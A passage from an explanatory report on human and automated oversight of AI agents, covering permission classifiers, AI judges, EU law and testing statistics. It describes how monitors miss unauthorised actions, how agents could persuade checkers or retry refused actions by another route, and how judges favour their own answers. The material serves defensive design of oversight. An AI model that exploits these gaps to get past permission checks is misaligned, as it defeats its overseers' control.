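Actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project skip the classifier. For everything else, a fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. The model reasons step by step, which takes more compute, only when the filter blocks an action.

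| | Fast filter alone | Fast filter, then slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions stopped (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |

If nearly all of 10,000 actions are safe, the filter flags about 850. The reasoning step, which takes more compute, then runs only on those 850 and clears about 810. Both steps process almost the same text, so the system can reuse most of the filter's computation.

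The slower check reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter let through. It can reduce false alarms, but it may also release dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would stop about nine of them, along with about 849 safe actions. With the slower check added, the system would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 safe ones.

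The miss rate is uncertain because dangerous actions are rare in real sessions and Anthropic had collected only 52. Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The later study's 89% catch rate, equivalent to an 11% miss rate, falls within that interval, though the two tests used different commands.

A false alarm doesn't usually require a person to step in, because Claude looks for a safer way to continue when the classifier blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Each check adds a short wait before the action runs, and some customers pay for the extra computing.

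OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Codex, which normally runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewing model, which approved them | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
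| Denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three. The sandbox had already made approval unnecessary for 93% of the actions before any reached the reviewing model.

The reviewing model approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so it seldom holds up work. But users approve almost everything, so this figure doesn't show that the model makes good decisions. It stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model does not guarantee security.

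### When the user hasn't said what is allowed

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a code submission has not necessarily agreed to overwrite its history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of unauthorised actions when requests were written to leave the permitted scope unclear. They do not consider this figure comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

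In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether spelling out the scope of the user's authorization would improve automated permission checks. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The user means only their own files, but the agent also proposes to delete a colleague's, and the automated check allows it.

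The researchers recorded these decisions and then had the checks judge the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change:

| Coding agent | Unauthorised actions let through: without the sentence | With it | Authorised actions blocked: without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
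| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas a stricter filter would have reduced misses but raised false alarms. Stating it helped because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable model can't infer a rule it hasn't been given, and switching to stronger models did not reliably help. With one stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same switch raised false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions from 23 to 134.

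The sentence also improved the agents' own behaviour. When the agents repeated all the tasks with it, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised proposal. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Users may therefore prevent more harm by including this sentence at the start than by reviewing dozens of approval requests later.

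Real users will probably gain less than this, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key and so never left out a rule that mattered, as a busy user might. The tasks were also ambiguous by design. The checks were inconsistent too. Claude Code's let through 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, so a team that tests an automated check should run each case several times.

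Stating the scope doesn't help if the check fails to enforce it. In one run, Codex's check rated 30 unauthorised actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but still let 16 through, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. An insurer could avoid this by making some limits absolute, such as blocking every payment above a handler's authority, however harmless it looks.

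### Tests and AI judges in place of human raters

Many reviewers judge the quality of an output rather than the safety of an action. The cheapest replacement for them is an ordinary program, often called a test. It can confirm in a fraction of a second that a payment equals the invoice minus the excess, and it gives the same result every time. But it checks only what somebody thought to specify, and it can't determine whether a letter is clear or answers the customer's question.

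An AI judge, a language model that grades an output against written criteria, can handle such questions and is far cheaper than a person. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) required about 500 hours of skilled human work to decide whether 2,458 criteria had been met in research reports and coding sessions. This averages about 12 minutes per criterion, including getting a second opinion and settling disagreements.

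By contrast, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three fast language models make 5,003 judgments each. This cost about $2 to $20 per model and took from 14 minutes to an hour and three quarters. Jev, a more specialised model that returns only probabilities, did the same work in 29 seconds for six cents. The models judged mostly shorter material than Peng and colleagues' long reports and coding sessions, but that can't account for a difference this large.

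Automated judges can also be about as accurate as people when the criteria are concrete. Peng and colleagues scored both against the final agreed labels. They calculated the share of met criteria that each identified correctly, did the same for unmet criteria, and averaged the two shares.

| Material | Best AI judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5 |
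| Coding sessions | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) | 90.5 |

The best judge was a different model in each row, and Gemini scored only 86.5 on the coding sessions. A company would have to find out which model works best on its own material before expecting similar results.

Judgments of quality often have no agreed answer to check against. *InsightPro* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 research ideas with those of three experts. The correlation between the model and the experts was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 between the experts themselves. The model is thus a reasonable substitute for one of these experts, but the experts agreed only moderately with each other, so a single expert is not a very reliable standard.

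How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The same AI judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that merging the ratings of people who disagree can make an AI judge appear to match or beat them.

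An average can also hide large differences between criteria. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, where 1 is perfect. An insurer might find that an LLM judge reliably detects a missing appeal deadline but is poor at recognising a cold tone. The insurer could then let the judge check for the deadline and have handlers rate the tone.

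A simple baseline helps show whether a judge is useful at all. In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's datasets, always giving the same rating matched the human label 60.0% of the time. The three fast language models matched it less often, between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* proposes continuing to collect some human ratings alongside the AI judge's, even after the judge has passed a test. Suppose the judge accepts 96% of 10,000 letters. Handlers rate a random 400 of them and accept 92%, while the judge accepts 95% of the same 400. The judge's acceptance rate is three points too high on this sample, so a better estimate for all the letters is 96% − 3% = 93%. This corrects the estimated error rate but doesn't identify which of the other 9,600 letters are wrong.

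### Checkers that repeat the producer's mistakes

A judge can do well on average and still miss the errors that matter if it tends to make the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose a model writes 50 wrong letters and the judge, a second model, catches 80% of errors in general. If the two err independently, ten wrong letters get through. But if both misread the same policy clause, and this caused 25 of the errors, the judge misses all 25 and five of the others, so 30 wrong letters get through.

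There is good evidence that AI models share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when Jev, a specialised model, was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For another specialised model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Passing uncertain cases from either model to a language model saved money, but because of these shared errors it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Some of these "errors" may reflect habits of the human raters that the written criteria did not mention.

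Adding judges only partly solves the problem. Peng and colleagues found that a majority vote improved reliability, but each additional vote helped less than the one before. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also notes that extra judges help less than one would expect from their number.

AI judges may also favour their own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges compared the same answers to medical questions as specialists did, without knowing which model had written them. They mostly agreed with the specialists on the best model, but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

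In some software projects, the AI product that writes code often reviews it too. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified agent-written code submissions and found that an AI had reviewed at least 8.8% of them. Among these AI-reviewed submissions, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of those it had written, while Claude Code reviewed 0.5% of its own. A reviewer from a different brand isn't necessarily independent, because two products can use the same model or models with similar weaknesses.

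Changing the information a checker receives may help more than changing its name. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole codebase and run the code. Earlier AI reviewers usually had access to little more than the changed lines. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, once the scope was clear, giving the check the results of the agent's earlier commands cut misses from 9% to 2%. Without those results, the check often couldn't identify whose job a cancellation command referred to.

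Giving an automated check more information can also make it worse. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier so that Claude can't persuade it to approve something. It also hides the results of commands, and found that the classifier did worse on dangerous actions when it could see both the explanations and the results. A sensible compromise may be to let the check see facts from a trusted source, such as who owns a file, but not the agent's argument for deleting it.

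To find out how many of the producer's mistakes a checker shares, a team should test it on errors the pipeline has actually made. Errors invented for the test may be easier to catch, because neither model would have made them.

### Approvals that a person should keep

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its main individual and team plans in August 2026, and it has since become the usual starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on, and its current documentation includes a warning against replacing review of sensitive operations with auto mode.

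This advice is consistent with the small gain from adding a person in the 1,053-person study. Spending 24 hours of a programmer's time to stop one more dangerous command is worthwhile if the command would delete a customer database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. The programmer can also protect the database without answering every prompt, because Claude Code lets users write rules that always require their approval for particular commands, such as publishing code, while the classifier handles the rest. With only a few such prompts a day, a reviewer could spend five minutes on each instead of ten seconds. No one has yet tested whether people would then catch many more dangerous commands.

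For the worst actions, restricting what an agent can access is safer than depending on a classifier or a human to review its commands. Willison favours running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent without the password to the customer database can't delete the database, even if both the classifier and a tired programmer approve the command.

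## Setting and changing the level of human involvement in an organisation

A company that has measured its reviewers and automated checks may find that some human steps aren't worth the time and effort they take. It can't always remove them, because the law requires human involvement in certain decisions. In the European Union, the main provisions are Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

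### Article 14 and Article 22

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems. Most are on a list in the Act that includes systems for screening job applicants, marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. The others are part of products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so a pipeline that handles claims for spoiled food is probably outside it.

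Developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires the company using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the risk. It does not generally require a person to approve every output, and for some systems it may be enough that someone watches and can step in. Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

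These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the list and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers simple software as well as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them as seriously. Refusing a loan is the usual example, and refusing an insurance claim probably counts too. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

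An insurer can therefore process many claims without a reviewer, as long as it has staff to deal with objections. German law goes further for insurance contracts and allows fully automated decisions that grant the customer's request. A German insurer could let the AI pay claims in full and send every refusal or reduction to a handler, since those are the cases where the customer has most to lose.

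### Reviewers in name only

A reviewer who signs whatever the AI produces does not satisfy either provision. The EU's data-protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not met this standard when it deactivated the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their part in the decisions little more than symbolic.

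A reviewer can also come in too late to affect the decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores that banks use to decide on loans. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if a fraud score practically settles an insurance claim, the insurer may not be able to count the handler who signs the letter afterwards as human involvement in the decision.

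Neither law sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a minimum reviewing time. To show that its reviewers properly check results, an insurer could record what they saw, how long they took, how often they changed the result and how many planted errors they caught.

### Liability for an approved error

If a handler approves a letter that wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer still owes the customer the money, because the insurance contract binds the company whoever or whatever made the decision. Employers in most European countries are also liable to outsiders for mistakes that employees make at work, and they have only limited rights to recover the money from the employee. Doctors and other professionals with duties of their own may be personally liable if they approve a bad recommendation.

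Regulators also hold the company mainly responsible. It can be fined under both laws, and under the GDPR it must compensate people harmed by a breach unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

The company may be able to recover some of its loss from the AI's supplier, depending on their contract. New EU product-liability rules make developers liable for defective software without proof of fault, but only for software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help with a refused payment. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves most other claims to national law. A reviewer's signature therefore does little to protect the company from liability unless the reviewer catches errors.

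### When partial automation is cheaper

Beyond the legal minimum, a company can choose how much of the work to leave to people. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a choice of how accurate to make the AI. Greater accuracy saves more human work, but each further improvement takes more data, computing and model size than the last. The total cost is lowest when the next improvement would cost as much as the wages it saves.

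To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an insurer pays handlers $400,000 a year to assess photographs of damage:

| Share of the work the AI does | Yearly cost of the AI | Wages for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| 80% | $120,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| 95% | $260,000 | $20,000 | $280,000 |
| 100% | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |

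The insurer should stop automating at about 80%. Going to 95% would save another $60,000 in wages but add $140,000 to the cost of the AI. Full automation may be technically possible, but it would cost more than having people do everything.

The savings from automation depend on an insurer's size, because developing the AI costs the same however much work it does. A small insurer that pays only $50,000 for this work would lose money by automating any of it, since even the cheapest system costs $60,000. But if a supplier develops the most accurate system and 50 insurers share its cost, each pays $12,000, and full automation becomes the cheapest choice for both the large and the small insurer.

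Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to work out how much human time a given accuracy saves. Choosing between eight equally likely types of damage takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits. If the AI narrows the choice to two, one bit remains, and on this view the person needs a third of the time they would need without the AI.

They applied the model to 420 tasks, across 263 occupations, that require people to look at something. They surveyed 3,778 people who know the work to find out how accurately each task must be done, and used GPT-4o to break the tasks into parts, with people checking the results. For a firm that develops its own system, automation was worthwhile for work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. When many firms shared a system, the percentage rose sharply and the system did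 most of the task.

The 11% is a share of pay for visual tasks, not of all pay. It also depends on the cost of training vision systems, which is very different from the cost of renting a ready-made language model. The general argument holds for language models if the last few points of accuracy are also the most expensive. Li and colleagues expect this, but they estimated it only for vision.

The model also assumes that human and AI work are perfect substitutes, so an hour of one can replace an equivalent amount of the other in any combination. This assumption leaves out the errors that reviewers miss or introduce, the time they need to regain context, and any added benefit from people and AI working together.

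The table leaves out the cost of checking the AI's work. If handlers had to check everything the AI did, and checking took a fifth as long as doing the work, the total at 80% would rise from $200,000 to $264,000. Partial automation would still be the cheapest choice, but it would save a third less. The model is therefore more useful for deciding whether to pay for a more accurate AI than for deciding how many reviewers to keep.

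### How many cases to test

Before a company stops reviewing some outputs, it needs evidence that those outputs will be good enough without review. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) analyses how many outputs experts have to evaluate first. The number depends on the quality margin, which is the gap between the error rate the company tolerates and the AI's actual error rate. It grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of evaluations. The paper also proves that no other method can avoid this growth.

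Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability, gives a rough idea of the numbers. If experts check n randomly chosen cases, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most:

e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, this has to be 0.05 or less, which gives n = ln(20) / (2ε²), or about 1.5 / ε². A margin of 5 percentage points takes about 600 cases, 2.5 points about 2,400, and one point about 15,000. If experts find errors in 2% of 600 cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 7%.

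Hoeffding's bound holds for any error rate, which makes it too loose when errors are rare. In the earlier claims example, the 8,000 letters with the highest confidence scores had an error rate of 1.25%. A random sample of 600 of them would contain about eight errors. From that sample, Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 6.3% on the true error rate, while an exact calculation gives about 2.4%.

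Cho and Sun use such an exact test, based on the binomial distribution. It asks how likely it would be to find so few errors if the true rate were at the limit. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a company needs:

| Errors found | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

These numbers are manageable because an AI that makes so few errors is well below the limit. An AI that is only just good enough needs far more cases. If its true error rate is 4%, it needs about 1,300 cases to have only an even chance of passing the test, and if the rate is 4.5%, it needs about 5,100. A company in this position may find it cheaper to improve the AI than to prove that it is good enough.

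When a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three hundred cases without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in 10,000 letters, an insurer would need 30,000 letters without one, and reading them at four minutes each would take 2,000 hours. For errors that rare, keeping the fixed rule for large refusals is more practical than testing.

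All these calculations assume that the expert recognises every error. If experts catch only 60% of errors, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1.7%. Experts in a test should therefore have more time than reviewers usually get, and a second expert should check at least some of their work.

### Testing several release rules at once

A company rarely considers just one rule. It might test 20 confidence thresholds and keep the one with the best results. If all 20 are too lenient, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%.

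Cho and Sun's method lets a company set and change the level of human involvement. It is meant for pipelines in which one AI writes an answer and a second AI, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback so the first can try again. The company has to choose the score an answer needs for release and the number of attempts the pipeline allows. Any answer that doesn't reach the score within that number of attempts goes to a person.

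In a pilot, the pipeline assigns each task a threshold at random and runs until an answer passes or the attempts run out. An expert then marks each passing answer as right or wrong. Each evaluation can be used to test several rules (combinations of a threshold and a maximum number of attempts), because an answer that passes on the second attempt would also go out under a rule with the same threshold that allows three or four. The method tests every rule strictly enough to keep the chance of approving even one bad rule below a chosen level, such as 5%. It then picks the approved rule that leaves the fewest tasks to people.

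Testing more rules requires more evidence for each one. If an insurer tests ten thresholds, a rule that allows the maximum number of attempts is sure to pass after 125 clean cases at its own threshold, compared with 59 if the insurer tests only that rule. The insurer can save a lot of expert time by choosing two or three plausible rules before the pilot.

Cho and Sun tried the method on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5% errors among the released answers. As experts evaluated more answers, the share of tasks that the pipeline could handle alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, which still left about three quarters of the work to people. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. The gain came from more evidence about which answers were safe to release and required no change to either AI. Simpler rules, which released an answer after the verifier had given consistently high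 scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or automated no more than 1.30% of the tasks.

The analysis also shows that a stricter threshold always reduces the number of answers that go out, but can raise the error rate among them. Allowing extra attempts is also risky, because the first AI may eventually produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A company should therefore test the exact rule it plans to use, and not assume that a stricter version of an approved rule is safe.

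The guarantee holds only while the pipeline is unchanged since the pilot and the tasks come from the same source. If a supplier replaces the model, the old evaluations prove nothing about the new one. Companies that rent a model should keep to a fixed version where they can and repeat the test before switching.

### Removing a check in stages

A passed test is still only a forecast of how the pipeline will do once people stop reading its output. A company can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by removing the check in four steps:

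1. **Run the new process beside the old one.** The pipeline marks the letters it would have released, but handlers still review everything. For a random sample, a handler decides the claim without seeing the AI's draft, since the draft could influence the result.
2. **Release low-risk cases first.** An insurer might start with small payments that have high confidence scores, and leave refusals for later or keep them with handlers for good.
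3. **Keep an audit sample.** People go on checking a random share of the released letters.
4. **Fix in advance what brings the check back.** Once the insurer has moved its handlers to other work and counted the savings, it has a reason to explain bad results away.

The first step saves no staff time while it lasts, but it need not take much. If handlers take 20 minutes to decide each of 600 claims from scratch, the test takes 200 hours. Reviewing the 8,000 high-scoring letters at four minutes each takes 533 hours every month, so stopping the reviews would make up for the time spent on the test in less than two weeks.

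### The size of an audit sample

Many companies audit a fixed percentage of outputs, but the precision of the estimated error rate depends mostly on how many are checked. Ten per cent of 300 letters is 30, and if all of them are right, the error rate could still be about 10%. Ten per cent of 100,000 letters is 10,000, which is more than most insurers need. It makes more sense to decide how large a change the audit must detect and calculate the sample size from that. An insurer that wants to assess refusals separately needs enough of them in the sample, even if they are a small part of the total.

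The insurer also has to choose how many errors bring the review back. Suppose it audits 100 released letters a month:

| Review returns after | If 1% of letters are wrong | If 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | 8% chance each month | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5 or more errors | 0.3% | 56% | 98% |

With a trigger of three, the insurer would bring back the review needlessly about once a year, but it would usually notice within a month if the error rate rose to 5%. With a trigger of five, the insurer would very rarely bring it back needlessly, but would miss a rise to 5% almost half the time in any one month. Three is the better choice if the review is easy to restore and errors are expensive. A larger sample would reduce both needless returns and missed rises.

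The insurer should bring the check back without waiting for the audit after events such as a new version of the model, a new type of policy, a jump in complaints, or a single error of a kind it had thought impossible. A monthly sample of 100 letters is unlikely to catch such an error, so complaints and corrections from customers need to reach the people who run the pipeline.

Restoring a check also takes staff. Resuming review of all 8,000 letters would take 533 hours a month, which requires more than four handlers each doing six hours of reviews a day. If those handlers have left, or have lost their skill through lack of practice, the insurer cannot carry out the plan. The plan is more realistic if the insurer restores review only for the affected type of claim and has the pipeline hold less urgent letters until handlers catch up.

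### How companies set the level

Companies differ on how much to involve people, partly because they are talking about different kinds of work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. According to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary of the study, the interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, and tools that fitted into the existing routine mostly achieved very little.

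The bottleneck was the people checking the output, as Wilmers and colleagues also found at Anthropic itself. AI Founders therefore advises companies to spend their next AI budget on redesigning work and adding capacity for checking, rather than on more user licences. This fits the earlier queueing calculations. But the companies were all customers of the firm that interviewed them, and interviews can't establish that reorganising caused the gains. Companies may have put more effort into reorganising where they already expected AI to be most useful.

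Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still required a person to steer the AI or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that humans remain involved.

The 88% describes current practice, not a target. It doesn't measure how much time people spent on each change or how many changes would have failed without them. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, has said people will keep oversight even as AI helps to build its successors. That commitment is about who stays in charge, so DeepMind could keep it even if the share of changes that need a person fell to 10%.

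OpenAI's figures suggest that a single level of human involvement makes little sense for a whole company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models). A team that monitors training runs could reasonably involve people far less than one that writes inference code. Staff at Anthropic make similar distinctions on their own initiative, and mostly delegate work that they can easily check or that matters little.

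The strongest objection to routine human approval comes from Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, who argued in an interview with The Register that human oversight of agents fails quickly because people stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* attributes the problem to approval fatigue and to what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to small departures from the rules when nothing bad follows.

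Amazon prefers to set agents' permissions with automated policies. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* (2026) attributes this preference to two problems inside the company, and mentions tired operators and the "goal-seeking behavior" of agents. A goal-seeking agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route, so a reviewer might have to refuse the same thing several times in different forms. An automated policy that denies access to a customer database works equally well however many times the agent tries.

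The number of agents strengthens this argument. *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (TechTarget, 2026) predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousand. If 1,000 agents each asked for ten approvals a day, at ten seconds each, people would spend a total of almost 28 hours a day on them. In *'Get the foundation right'*, Moore (2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, also argues that AI safety can't depend on an "emergency brake" and wants companies to be bold in deploying AI. Amazon sells computing services to companies that run agents, so it benefits if they follow this advice. Brandwine's claim about attention is nevertheless consistent with Anthropic's test, in which people stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

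Elsewhere, Amazon added further reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after incidents. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes internal documents that mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with such changes, and reports lost orders and revenue. Amazon replied that only one incident had directly involved AI, and that it happened because an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

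This is compatible with Brandwine's position. He objects to people approving a rapid stream of actions. A senior engineer reviewing code changes makes fewer, larger decisions and may know that the wiki is out of date. An automated permission policy would probably not have prevented the incident, because the engineer presumably had permission to make the change.
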